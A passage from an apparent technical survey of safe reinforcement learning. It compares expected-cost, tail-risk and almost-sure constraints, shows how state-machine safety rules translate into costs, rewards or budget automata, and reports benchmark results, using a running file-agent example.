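The right ranking depends on how the harm from repeated violations adds up. If a violation means a drone hits a building, the first violation is what matters, and the erratic policy is far better. If a violation means the agent loses a file, losing one per run may be a nuisance, while losing 100 in one run could ruin a project.

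Wachi and colleagues also mention constraints on variance, which researchers have mainly used for financial returns. The number of violations has a variance of 0 under the steady policy and 99 under the erratic one. But a policy that caused exactly 50 violations in every run would also have a variance of 0, so a variance limit makes little sense without a limit on the mean.

### Putting a price on cost

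To find a good policy within a budget, most methods turn the budget into a price. The Lagrangian method combines the reward and the constraint into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − ξ)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of expected cost. The method repeats three steps:

1. With λ fixed, improve the policy as if the reward for each step were r − λc.
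2. Estimate the policy's expected cost V_c.
3. Change λ to max(0, λ + η (V_c − ξ)), where η is a small positive step size, so that the price rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

If rewards and costs have the same discount factor, step 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues consider this one reason why the expected cumulative constraint is so popular.

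For the file agent, with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, quick mode is worth 182 − 0.091λ and careful mode is always worth 100. The two are equal at λ = 901. Suppose the budget is 0.05, λ starts at 0 and η is 1,000, a large value that suits such small costs. The agent first chooses quick mode, which is over budget by 0.041, so λ rises by 41 each round. After 22 rounds, λ passes 901 and the agent switches to careful mode. Careful mode is under budget by 0.05, so λ falls by 50 and the agent switches back. λ then keeps moving around 901, and in the long run the agent chooses quick mode in 55 per cent of the rounds.

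Neither mode is the best solution to this problem, because quick mode breaks the budget and careful mode leaves it unused. If the agent picks its mode at random at the start of each run, with a 55 per cent chance of quick mode, the expected cost is exactly 0.05 and the expected reward is 145, compared with 100 for careful mode. In an unconstrained MDP, an agent never gains by randomising between two options, because one of them is always at least as good as the mixture. With a budget, randomising can help because a mixture can meet the limit exactly even when neither option does.

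Mixing also explains why tightening a budget can reduce reward by more than loosening it by the same amount would add. For the file agent, each extra 0.01 of budget adds about 9 units of reward until the budget reaches 0.091. At that point the agent can always use quick mode, so a larger budget adds nothing. More generally, if an agent can randomise between policies, each equal increase in budget adds no more to the best achievable reward than the one before.

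Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that under certain conditions the linear program that finds the best constrained policy has the same optimal value as the dual program from the Lagrangian approach. The right Lagrange multiplier therefore leads to the same optimum as the original problem. The paper also gives a linear program that computes an optimal mixture of deterministic policies.

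The agent needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, if at least one policy satisfies M constraints of this kind, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, the agent need only randomise between two actions in one state.

Even so, there are reasons to avoid randomization. McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* lists predictability, trustworthiness, low cost and easier coordination between agents among the advantages of deterministic policies. A user who loses files may not be reassured to learn that the agent chose quick mode at random, even if the criterion allowed it.

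The exact optimum can also be hard to compute. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) presents an efficient algorithm that matches the best constrained reward but may exceed the constraint's limit by a small ε. The algorithm handles expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can offer a better guarantee across this class of problems.

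### Averages and tails in benchmarks

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven methods for limiting expected cost on eight robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and called it safe if its average cost per run stayed below 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which multiplies cost by a weight that adjusts as described above, was safe in 96 per cent of the 24 cases but achieved the highest safe reward in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the cost limit, was safe in 71 per cent and achieved the highest safe reward in eight. Subtracting cost from the reward with a fixed weight was safe in only half.

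These results describe the finished policies, and a CMDP constraint on the final policy does not limit the harm done while the agent learns it. In a comparison of four methods on a task where a simulated humanoid must walk below a speed limit, all but FOCOPS exceeded the budget during training, although all four ended within it. P3O's excess, averaged over training, was larger than the budget itself.

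CRAX reports average costs, so an agent that counts as safe there could still have some very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming looked for exactly this. They trained agents on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark, and then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. The budget was again 25, and they recorded both the mean cost and the average cost of the worst ten episodes. Some of their results for methods that limit expected cost were:

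| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals among hazards | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Drive to goals among hazards | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Push a block among hazards | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

CPO met the budget on average, but the cost of its worst episodes was more than five times the budget. On the block-pushing task, the worst tenth of SAC-Lagrangian's episodes averaged 9.5 times the mean cost. The maximum possible ratio is 10, so those episodes accounted for nearly all of the cost, much as with the erratic policy. Both agents also achieved little or nothing at their tasks, so a low average cost did not mean they had learned to work safely.

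Controlling the tail directly was not enough on the navigation tasks. One approach is to update λ using the CVaR of episode cost instead of the mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* shows that λ then rises at least as fast as it does with the mean, and that the two updates are equal only if every episode has the same cost. Tetteh and Fleming tried this and three other kinds of constraint on the first driving task. As they tightened the constraints, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

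They had more success on tasks that involved running below a speed limit. Their own method, which penalises predicted tail costs, kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks. In a smaller comparison, Lagrangian methods with a lower budget for the mean also produced safe tails. The results may be better because a running robot can earn a high reward in almost every episode without breaking the limit. On a navigation task that involved pressing buttons, only 7 per cent of episodes were within budget, and not all of those earned a high reward. But at least one method controlled the tail on each running task, while none did on any navigation task, so another difference between the two groups of tasks could be responsible.

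The evidence on tail costs is limited. Most results come from three training runs per method, and each tail estimate uses only ten episodes. In CRAX, the margin of error with three runs was about 40 per cent of the average score. Tetteh and Fleming also trained most agents for only a million steps, so longer training might lower some of the costs. Even large errors would not bring a tail cost of 139 below 25, but they could easily change how the methods rank.

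### Do averages permit disasters?

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) object in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that safety on average does not suit applications such as Mars rovers, where a single violation may end the mission. Days of safe driving cannot make up for driving off a cliff. The objection applies to any harm that cannot be repaired or compensated, because lowering ξ makes such a harm rarer but does not rule it out.

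However, a ban on all violations is useless if every useful policy carries some risk. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which must deal with unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors. If no policy for driving the car can reduce the probability of a collision to zero, an almost-sure constraint rules out a car that crashes once in a billion kilometres along with one that crashes every day. A car that never leaves the garage would satisfy the constraint but serve no purpose. A budget can allow the first car and exclude the second, but somebody has to justify the level of risk it allows.

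The almost-sure approach has this problem too. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an agent may reach a state where every action has a safety cost of 0.5 when the limit is 0.1. To guarantee safety during training, they assume that the agent can make an emergency stop and return to the start. Stopping can be expensive in a hazardous environment, as they acknowledge, because a person may have to intervene, and nobody can do so on Mars.

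Many harms are also a matter of degree. A ban on ever losing a draft might force the file agent to make a backup after every keystroke, even though its owner would accept one lost draft a year in return for faster work. It is reasonable to limit the average harm when harms are small, repairable and roughly additive. The owner can limit the average number of lost drafts and separately forbid the agent to delete the production database.

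## Can a state-machine rule be rewritten as expected cost or reward?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of numbers. To train the file agent to keep the backup rule, a designer therefore usually has to turn the rule into a cost or a reward. Whether this works depends on what the translation needs to preserve:

- The set of allowed policies: a policy meets the bound on cost exactly when it meets the rule.
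- The best policy: every policy that is best under the new objective also has the highest achievable probability of keeping the rule.
- Near-optimality: every policy that is close to the best under the new objective is also close to the best under the rule.

An assessor checking a finished policy needs the set of allowed policies, while a designer training an agent needs the best policy and usually the near-optimal ones too, because learning algorithms seldom find the exact optimum.

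### Charging for the first violation

In the product of the environment and the automaton, breaking the backup rule means entering the permanent state "violated". Suppose the designer charges a cost of 1 when a run enters that state and nothing at any other step. A run can enter it only once, so without discounting its total cost is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

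expected total cost = Pr( the run ever enters "violated" )

The right-hand side is the reach probability. To compute it for a policy π, let x be a pair of an environment state and an automaton state in which the rule is still intact, and let J(x) be the expected cost from x onwards. Then

J(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) · ( P′(violated | x, a) + Σₓ′ P′(x′ | x, a) · J(x′) )

where x′ ranges over the pairs in which the rule is still intact. The first term in the brackets is the chance of paying the cost on this step, and the second is the expected cost still to come. For a horizon of n steps, one sets J to 0 everywhere and applies the equation n times. The recursion for pₙ given earlier works in the same way, except that it takes the best action at each step instead of following a given policy.

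In quick mode, the equation is J = 0.001 + 0.999 J, so J = 1, and a violation is certain to happen eventually. In careful mode, the equation is J = J, which every number satisfies. The correct value is the smallest nonnegative solution, which is 0. An algorithm that starts from 0 will find it, but one that starts from 0.5 will stay at 0.5.

This translation preserves everything on the list. Expected cost equals violation probability for every policy, so limiting expected cost to δ also limits violation probability to δ, and a policy within ε of optimal for one is within ε of optimal for the other. The translation also turns a joint chance constraint into an expected cumulative constraint, which standard methods for constrained MDPs can handle.

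The result depends on charging only once. If runs continue after a violation and the designer charges 1 each time, the expected cost is the expected number of violations, K. This gives only an upper limit on the reach probability, known as the union bound:

Pr( K ≥ 1 ) ≤ E(K) = Pr( violation at step 0 ) + Pr( violation at step 1 ) + …

A budget of 0.05 on E(K) therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.05, but it also excludes some policies that meet that limit. For example, the erratic policy described earlier, which causes 100 violations in one run out of 100, has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected cost of 1. The expected cost equals the violation probability only if no run contains more than one violation.

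The union bound is still useful for combining rules. If an agent must keep 20 rules and breaks each with probability at most 0.0025, it breaks at least one with probability at most 0.05. This holds even if the violations tend to occur together.

### What discounting changes

Most learning algorithms discount costs, and the equality then breaks down. If the first violation happens at step N, the run's discounted cost is γᴺ, or 0 if there is no violation. The expected cost is

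V_c = E( γᴺ ) = Pr( N = 0 ) + γ · Pr( N = 1 ) + γ² · Pr( N = 2 ) + …

For quick mode with γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost is 0.091, as found earlier, or 0.090 if the cost is incurred one step later, when the agent is already in "violated". Yet quick mode breaks the rule within 1,000 steps with probability 0.632, and eventually with probability 1.

If γ is again the chance that a run continues after each step, runs last 100 steps on average and γᴺ is the chance that a run is still going at step N. V_c, which is 0.091 in quick mode, is therefore the probability that a violation occurs before the run stops. In that mode, the chance of a violation is 0.001 per step and a stop is ten times as likely, so the violation comes first in about one run in 11.

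If the agent's real runs end at random in this way, the discounted cost equals the probability of a violation during a run. If every run lasts exactly 100 steps, quick mode's violation probability is 0.095, so the discounted cost is a fair approximation. But if the agent works for months without a restart, the discounted cost corresponds to a much shorter deployment than the real one.

A zero cost budget, V_c ≤ 0, allows the same policies as the rule that a violation must have probability zero, whatever the discount factor. Every power of γ is positive, so the discounted cost is 0 exactly when the violation probability is 0.

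For a positive limit over a fixed horizon, a designer can choose a budget strict enough to guarantee the limit. Any violation in the first n steps adds at least γⁿ⁻¹ to the discounted cost of its run. So

Pr( violation within n steps ) ≤ V_c / γⁿ⁻¹

and a budget of δ · γⁿ⁻¹ guarantees a violation probability of at most δ. With γ = 0.99, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the budget is about 0.018. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A policy that has a 4 per cent chance of breaking the rule on its first step, and none afterwards, meets the limit of 0.05 but has a discounted cost of 0.04, so the budget excludes it.

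The budget becomes very strict if the horizon is much longer than 1/(1 − γ). For 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, it is about 0.000002, and a policy with a constant risk per step would have to be more than 2,000 times as safe as the limit requires. With γ = 0.999, the budget is again about 0.018, and that factor falls to less than three. So the discount factor should match the period over which the designer wants the guarantee.

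Without a horizon, every positive budget allows some policies that are certain to break the rule eventually, because a small enough constant risk at each step stays within the budget.

### When the discounted ranking is wrong

Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose the file agent's storage system sometimes loses track of backups, so that every step carries a small risk of breaking the rule. At the start, the agent must choose whether to stay on this system for good or move all the files to a new one. The move breaks the rule with probability 0.1, but if it succeeds, no violation can happen afterwards. The expected costs are:

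| Measure | Move | Stay, risk 0.001 per step | Stay, risk 0.0001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| Discounted cost, γ = 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| Probability of ever breaking the rule | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should move to keep the rule for ever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, staying has the lower discounted cost whether the risk is 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. To rank moving first, γ has to exceed about 0.991 for the higher risk and about 0.9991 for the lower one, so raising it to 0.999 corrects the ranking only for the higher risk. No value of γ below 1 is high enough for every level of risk.

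### Penalties in the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule is simpler than setting a separate cost budget. The penalty must be large enough that the agent never gains by breaking the rule. For the file agent, we can calculate the required size exactly.

Let h be the probability that quick mode breaks the rule on a given step, and p the penalty. Quick mode's value is then

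V = 2 − h p + 0.99 (1 − h) V

Careful mode is worth 100. Setting V = 100 gives the penalty at which the two modes are equal:

100 = 2 − h p + 99 (1 − h), so p = 1/h − 99

At h = 0.001, the penalty must exceed 901, the same value at which the Lagrangian method switched modes. At h = 0.0001, it must exceed 9,901. If the penalty is applied one step later, in the violated state, discounting raises these thresholds to about 910 and 10,001.

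The less often quick mode fails, the larger the penalty has to be, because the agent expects to incur it less often. A designer who believes the risk of failure is 0.001 might choose a penalty of 1,000 to be safe. If the risk is really 0.0001, the agent will prefer quick mode and will eventually break the rule.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies when penalties of this kind are enough. It considers systems without randomness and assumes that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps T. The paper proves that there is then a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much reward as the best policy that a hard constraint would allow. The designer therefore only has to make the penalty big enough.

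How big depends on T. The formula in Massiani and colleagues divides by γ to the power T, so the sufficient penalty can grow exponentially with the time between the fatal mistake and its consequence. Suppose the file agent's clean-up job takes n steps to delete an unsaved file, and no backup is possible in the meantime. Until then, the agent earns 2 per step instead of 1, and afterwards it earns nothing. Starting the job is worth

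200 (1 − 0.99ⁿ) − 0.99ⁿ · p

compared with 100 for ordinary careful work. To make the job unattractive, the penalty must exceed 100/0.99ⁿ − 200. If the deletion comes within 68 steps, the agent needs no penalty, because losing its future rewards is deterrent enough. For a delay of 100 steps, the penalty must exceed 73. For 500 steps, it must exceed about 15,000, and for 1,000 steps about 2.3 million.

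The designer can avoid such numbers by applying the penalty when the agent starts the job. A penalty of 100 is then enough for any delay. Massiani and colleagues likewise conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. But the designer has to know which states are doomed, which means knowing at least part of the controllable safe set.

The penalty needed for safety also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the desired orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty produced a safe policy. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance, regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be about 111, although the reward was never more than 1. A reward that discouraged high speed and use of the thruster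 required a penalty of about 136. Designers often shape rewards in these ways to speed up learning, but here the shaping made it rewarding to enter some states from which failure was unavoidable.

The proof doesn't cover quick mode, whose violations are random. But a similar argument works in a finite MDP if a policy with no risk of violation exists. There are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. Any of these that risks a violation has a discounted cost above zero, so a large enough penalty makes it worse than the best policy with no risk. The penalty needed still depends on the transition probabilities, as in the formula 1/h − 99.

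The argument fails if every policy carries some risk. As the penalty rises, it gradually outweighs the reward, until the agent optimizes for little except avoiding failure. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in this situation and suggest bounding the risk instead.

But a penalty cannot reliably replace a bound on risk. In their example, an agent can either stay safe for no reward or take a risky action that earns a reward and leads to failure. With the risk budget they chose, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes this policy optimal, but both actions then have the same value, so every other probability is optimal too. An algorithm that maximises the penalised reward could therefore take the risky action every time. The file agent has the same problem at a penalty of 901, where using quick mode in 55 per cent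 of runs has the same value as using it in all of them.

### Reward machines

In these examples, a designer who knows the transition probabilities P can find a suitable penalty or discount factor. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually doesn't know P. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked whether a single translation can work for every P. In their setting, the designer knows the states, actions and labels when choosing the rewards, but not P.

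They allow the rewards to come from a reward machine, which is a finite state machine that reads the run and outputs a reward at each step. It consists of

R = (U, u₀, δ_u, δ_r)

where U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, δ_u determines the next machine state, and δ_r determines the reward. The automaton for the backup rule becomes a reward machine if it outputs −1 on the move from "unsaved" to "violated" and 0 on every other move. Running the machine alongside the environment turns these rewards into ordinary ones that depend only on the current pair of states and the action.

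Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine with discounting preserves the best policy for every P, even for the simple goal of reaching a certain state. They add that the proof is easy to adapt to safety. The storage example shows how:

1. Choose any reward machine and any discount factor. Suppose first that the old storage system is perfectly safe, while the move still breaks the rule with probability 0.1. Staying is then the best policy under the rule, so its expected reward must exceed that of moving by some gap g.
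2. Now give the old system a tiny risk per step. Runs on it will almost always look the same as before for a very long time, and discounting makes any rewards after that time negligible. If the risk is small enough, the expected reward of staying changes by less than g.
3. The rewards therefore still favour staying. But staying is now certain to break the rule eventually, while moving breaks it with probability 0.1.

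More memory would not help, because the argument does not require U to be finite. It applies even to rewards that depend on the entire history of the run.

This is compatible with the finite penalties that Massiani and colleagues found, because their penalty may depend on how the system behaves, whereas the designer in Alur and colleagues' theorem must fix the rewards before knowing this. The theorem undermines a literal reading of the reward hypothesis. "Keep this rule forever with the highest possible probability" is a clear goal, but no discounted reward chosen without knowledge of P captures it in every environment.

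Existing methods for LTL work around this with a parameter. Alur and colleagues describe one that runs an automaton for the formula alongside the environment and uses two discount factors. In the accepting states, which a run must visit infinitely often to satisfy the formula, the method gives a reward and applies the smaller factor. In all other states, it gives no reward and applies the larger one. If both factors are close enough to 1, the best policy under these rewards is also best for the formula. How close they must be depends on P, as in the storage example.

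### Changing the environment as well

A designer can also change the environment in which the agent learns. For example, the designer can replace several discount factors with the largest one, γ_max, by adding a state without rewards and sending the agent there from each state s with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max. A small adjustment to the rewards then keeps the values the same. This again treats discounting as a chance of stopping.

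Alur and colleagues call such a translation a sampling-based reduction. The new environment may have extra states, extra actions and random jumps. But one must be able to simulate it without knowing P, by taking steps in the original environment, with at most one real step for each simulated step. They call a reduction robust if it preserves near-optimality.

They prove that no robust reduction of this kind turns every safety property into discounted rewards. This is because a small enough change in the transition probabilities P alters every policy's discounted reward only slightly, but can make the probability of keeping a rule for ever jump. For example, staying on a perfectly safe storage system keeps the rule with probability 1, but if each step carries a one-in-a-billion risk of breaking it, that probability drops to 0.

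Suppose a robust reduction existed. Take two environments, one where the old system is perfectly safe and one where it carries a tiny risk. Because the designer doesn't know P, the reduction must produce the same rewards for both. A small change in P changes discounted rewards only slightly, so a policy that is best in the risky environment must be nearly best in the safe one. Because the reduction is robust, that policy must also be nearly best under the rule there. But the best policy in the risky environment is to move, which in the safe environment adds a 10 per cent chance of a violation for no benefit. Alur and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the best policy for the slightly altered environment is certain to break the rule in the original one.

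The proof does not rule out reductions that take an unlimited number of real steps for each simulated one. Alur and colleagues list this as an open problem but note that such a simulation could be very slow.

### Average reward instead of discounted reward

Since discounting causes the trouble, one can try the long-run average instead. Its value for a policy is the limit, as t grows, of the expected reward per step over the first t steps. (If there is no single limit, the definition takes the lowest value that the average keeps returning close to.)

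Safety properties can be translated exactly into long-run average reward. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine with two states that gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on. A run that never breaks the rule has a long-run average of 1, while a run that breaks it has an average of 0, even if the violation comes after a million steps, because the earlier rewards become negligible as the run continues. A policy's expected average is therefore its probability of never breaking the rule. As with undiscounted cost, the translation therefore preserves which policies are allowed, which is best and which are near-optimal. In the storage example, moving has a value of 0.9 and staying has a value of 0.

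Liveness properties, such as a requirement to make backups infinitely often, are harder to express as reward. Alur and colleagues show that no machine that reads only the labels, such as "backup", can express this requirement through average reward in every environment. Suppose an agent has two options. The first very probably leads to a backup at every step forever, but has a small chance of leading to no more backups. The second is certain to lead to one backup every m steps, so only it satisfies the requirement with probability 1. But if m is very large, nearly all of its steps look like those of an agent that never makes a backup, so its average reward is barely higher than that agent's. The first option then has the higher average reward.

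This left open whether a machine could succeed if its design took account of the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can. The result covers all ω-regular properties, which are those that finite automata on infinite runs can recognise, and these include all LTL formulas.

The machine that assigns rewards needs memory. The paper gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current step, a car that visits once and then waits elsewhere gets the same long-run average reward as a car that waits in that other place from the start, because a single visit does not affect the average. A machine that counts visits can reward the first car and not the second.

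In the general construction, the machine runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment and pairs their states. It finds sets of these pairs, with one action assigned to each pair, such that an agent following the actions never leaves the set and keeps returning to every pair in it. If staying in a set satisfies the formula, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in that set and follows its actions, and the rewards stop if the agent deviates.

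The designer doesn't know P, and so may not know which transitions are possible or where the agent can settle. The machine therefore records every transition the run has taken and uses this record to identify places where the agent can settle. A set of states may look like such a place until an unexpected transition leads out of it. The machine updates its list of places after each new transition, and an agent that lost its rewards by deviating can then earn them again. If the agent stays in one place forever, the machine will eventually record every relevant transition there with probability 1.

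The translation works because a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and because for every policy, there is some policy whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's probability of satisfying the formula. The best achievable average reward therefore equals the best achievable probability. Any policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability, including when ε is zero.

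This translation into average reward doesn't preserve the set of allowed policies. An agent that makes backups forever, but in a different pattern from the one the machine selects, can satisfy the formula with certainty and still earn little or no reward. An average reward of at least 0.95 guarantees that the policy satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.95, but a lower average doesn't show whether the policy meets that threshold.

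The translation can also produce a very large machine, because the machine needs a separate state for every set of transitions it might have seen. The small product for the file agent has six pairs of states, three actions and two possible next states of the disk. That gives up to 36 transitions, and so up to 2³⁶ sets, or about 69 billion. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, the machine doesn't need to be larger than the automaton for the formula. For a pure safety property, the two-state machine described above is enough.

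Learning from average rewards comes with weaker guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* presents an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and tolerates an error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and every round after some point produces an optimal policy. But nobody can tell when the algorithm has reached that point. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every safety property after a number of samples known in advance.

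The average is also as sensitive to small errors in P as the rule itself. Because the translation is exact, the average equals the probability of keeping the rule. If that probability jumps when a risk changes from zero to one in a billion, the average must jump too.

### Ranking policies and accepting them

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. It considers only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone.

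They show that LTL can rank policies in ways that discounted rewards cannot, with or without a reward machine. The reason is again a jump, this time when the policy changes. Suppose an agent in a repeating task breaks the rule with probability x on each round, where its policy sets x. The probability of keeping the rule forever is 1 if x = 0 and 0 if x > 0. LTL therefore ranks x = 0 first and all other values equal last. Discounted reward cannot produce this ranking because it changes continuously with x, so if it is the same for every x above 0, it must also have that value at x = 0.

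Discounted rewards can also produce rankings that LTL cannot. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. If neither the environment nor the policies involve any randomness, each policy has only one run, so a formula can sort the policies into at most two groups. It cannot rank a policy that loses no files first, one that loses a single draft second, and one that loses 48,218 files third. A discounted penalty for each lost file can produce this ranking.

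Long-run average reward cannot distinguish two policies that behave differently at first and identically later, whereas both LTL and discounted rewards can. Subramani and colleagues define average reward without a machine, so nothing records an early violation. Safety properties can still be translated exactly into average reward by adding a two-state machine, because the violation then affects every later reward.

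These results concern rankings of policies, but a safety criterion only has to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Subramani and colleagues note that such a division contains less information than a full ranking, and they chose rankings because they reveal finer differences between formalisms. That choice makes sense for studying training signals, which have to indicate which of two imperfect policies is better. However, an impossibility result about rankings may not apply to constraints.

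In the repeating task, for example, no discounted reward can rank the policies as LTL does, but a discounted cost with a budget of zero accepts x = 0 and rejects every other value, as the rule requires. If the designer accepts a violation probability of up to 0.05, an undiscounted cost can also express that limit exactly. Undiscounted cost falls outside the comparison's standard rewards and reward machines, both of which discount.

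## Can a value-function bound be rewritten as a state machine?

A designer may also need to translate a value-function bound into a state machine. Searching the product for a forbidden state and computing the controllable safe set both require a rule about what may happen in a single run. If the file agent's owner has set a budget for lost files, the designer can use these methods only by turning the budget into such a rule.

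A value-function bound that requires the worst margin of a run never to be negative is already a state-machine criterion, because it is equivalent to forbidding the unsafe states. Whether a bound on cumulative cost can be rewritten as a state machine depends on whether the budget applies to every run or to the average over runs.

### Keeping a balance

Suppose that every run must stay within the budget, as in the almost-sure cumulative constraint. Writing cₜ for the cost of step t and γ for the discount factor on costs, the requirement is

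c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ≤ ξ

Costs are never negative, so the running total never falls. A run therefore breaks the bound exactly when its running total exceeds ξ at some finite step. To detect this, one can keep track of the remaining budget η:

ηₜ = ( ξ − c₀ − γ c₁ − … − γᵗ⁻¹ cₜ₋₁ ) / γᵗ

The division by γᵗ converts the remainder into the prices of step t, when a cost of 1 uses up only γᵗ of the original budget. The balance then follows a simple rule that does not mention t:

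η₀ = ξ and ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ

The total up to and including step t is within budget exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ, or equivalently ηₜ₊₁ ≥ 0. Once the balance is negative, it stays negative. So a run meets the bound exactly when its balance never falls below zero. Wachi and colleagues also state this equivalence, but the sum in their printed lemma leaves out the current cost.

Adding the balance η to the environment state works like the product construction, with η in place of the automaton state. States with η < 0 are forbidden. This translation is exact for any discount factor because it accepts the same runs as the original bound.

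Without discounting, and with a cost of 1 per lost file, η is the number of files the agent can still lose. With discounting, the remaining budget grows at each step, by about 1 per cent for γ = 0.99. An agent that starts with a budget of 3 and loses a file on its first step has 2 left, but if it loses nothing more, its budget is above 3 again by step 41.

At a balance of 100, the interest covers the loss of one file per step. An agent that starts with a budget of 3 reaches this balance if it loses nothing for 349 steps, and it can then lose one file at every step forever without breaking the bound. Few owners who set a budget of three files would expect this.

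### Training an agent on its balance

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022; "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented") uses the balance, or remaining budget, to train agents. It keeps the learning algorithm the same but wraps the environment in a program that adds the balance to the agent's observations. The program also replaces the task cost, which the agent tries to minimise, with a fixed penalty n at every step where the balance is negative.

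If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would stay within budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with finite cost for that problem is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. A computer needs a finite penalty n, and they show that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows. For any particular n, however, the agent may still gain by risking overspending if it is rare enough.

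The best action can depend on the remaining budget as well as on the physical state. A robot with most of its budget left can take a shortcut past a hazard, but it should avoid that shortcut when the budget is nearly gone. Sootla and colleagues tested this on a simulated double pendulum by hiding the remaining budget from the agent while keeping the penalty. The agent then left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at the task.

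In another test, an agent had to swing a single pendulum upright with a budget of 30. The researchers added the wrapper to three standard learning algorithms, and all the test runs stayed within budget. Some runs went over budget with Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms, which limit only the average. On the double pendulum, the average-based methods met their limit by prioritizing safety from some starting positions and the task from others.

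Sootla and colleagues describe the wrapped policies as safe with probability 1, but they generally tested each policy on only 100 runs, which can easily miss rare budget violations. On a harder navigation task, a few runs did exceed the budget. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more such runs, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. The method also does nothing to prevent budget violations during training.

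All the experiments with the wrapper used a discount factor of 1 for safety costs, so the remaining budget did not grow between steps. Because the budget is the starting value of η, the researchers could change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

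### A budget in five states

The balance can in general take infinitely many values, but a finite automaton has only finitely many states. Finitely many states are sometimes enough, for example when γ = 0.5, the budget is 1.5, and each step has a cost of 0 or 1.

The most that a run can still cost is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the balance is 2 or more, the agent can therefore never overspend, and one state, "safe for ever", can stand for all such balances. Another state, "violated", stands for all the negative ones. The update η′ = (η − c)/0.5 gives the rest:

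| Current balance | after a cost of 0 | after a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (start) | safe for ever | 1 |
| 1 | safe for ever | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | violated |
| safe for ever | safe for ever | safe for ever |
| violated | violated | violated |

This automaton accepts exactly the runs whose discounted cost is at most 1.5. Its only rule is that if the first two steps both cost 1, every later step must cost 0. A run that costs 1, then 0, then 1 at every later step has a discounted cost of exactly 1.5, so the automaton accepts it.

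The same construction works whenever 1/γ is a whole number m, the costs are whole numbers and the budget is a fraction p/q. The update is then η′ = m(η − c), so every later balance is also a multiple of 1/q. Only finitely many such multiples lie between 0 and the level at which the agent is safe forever, so the automaton needs finitely many states.

### Why 0.99 has no exact automaton

*Comparator Automata in Quantitative Verification* (Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi, 2018) studies automata that read two sequences of numbers side by side and determine which has the larger discounted sum. To compare a run with a budget, the second sequence is the budget followed by zeros. The paper proves that such a comparator can be finite if and only if 1/γ is a whole number. For every other rational value of 1/γ, it constructs a threshold that no finite automaton can check exactly.

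For γ = 0.99, 1/γ is 100/99, so there is no finite comparator. A budget of 3 lost files shows what goes wrong. The update is

η′ = 100 (η − c) / 99

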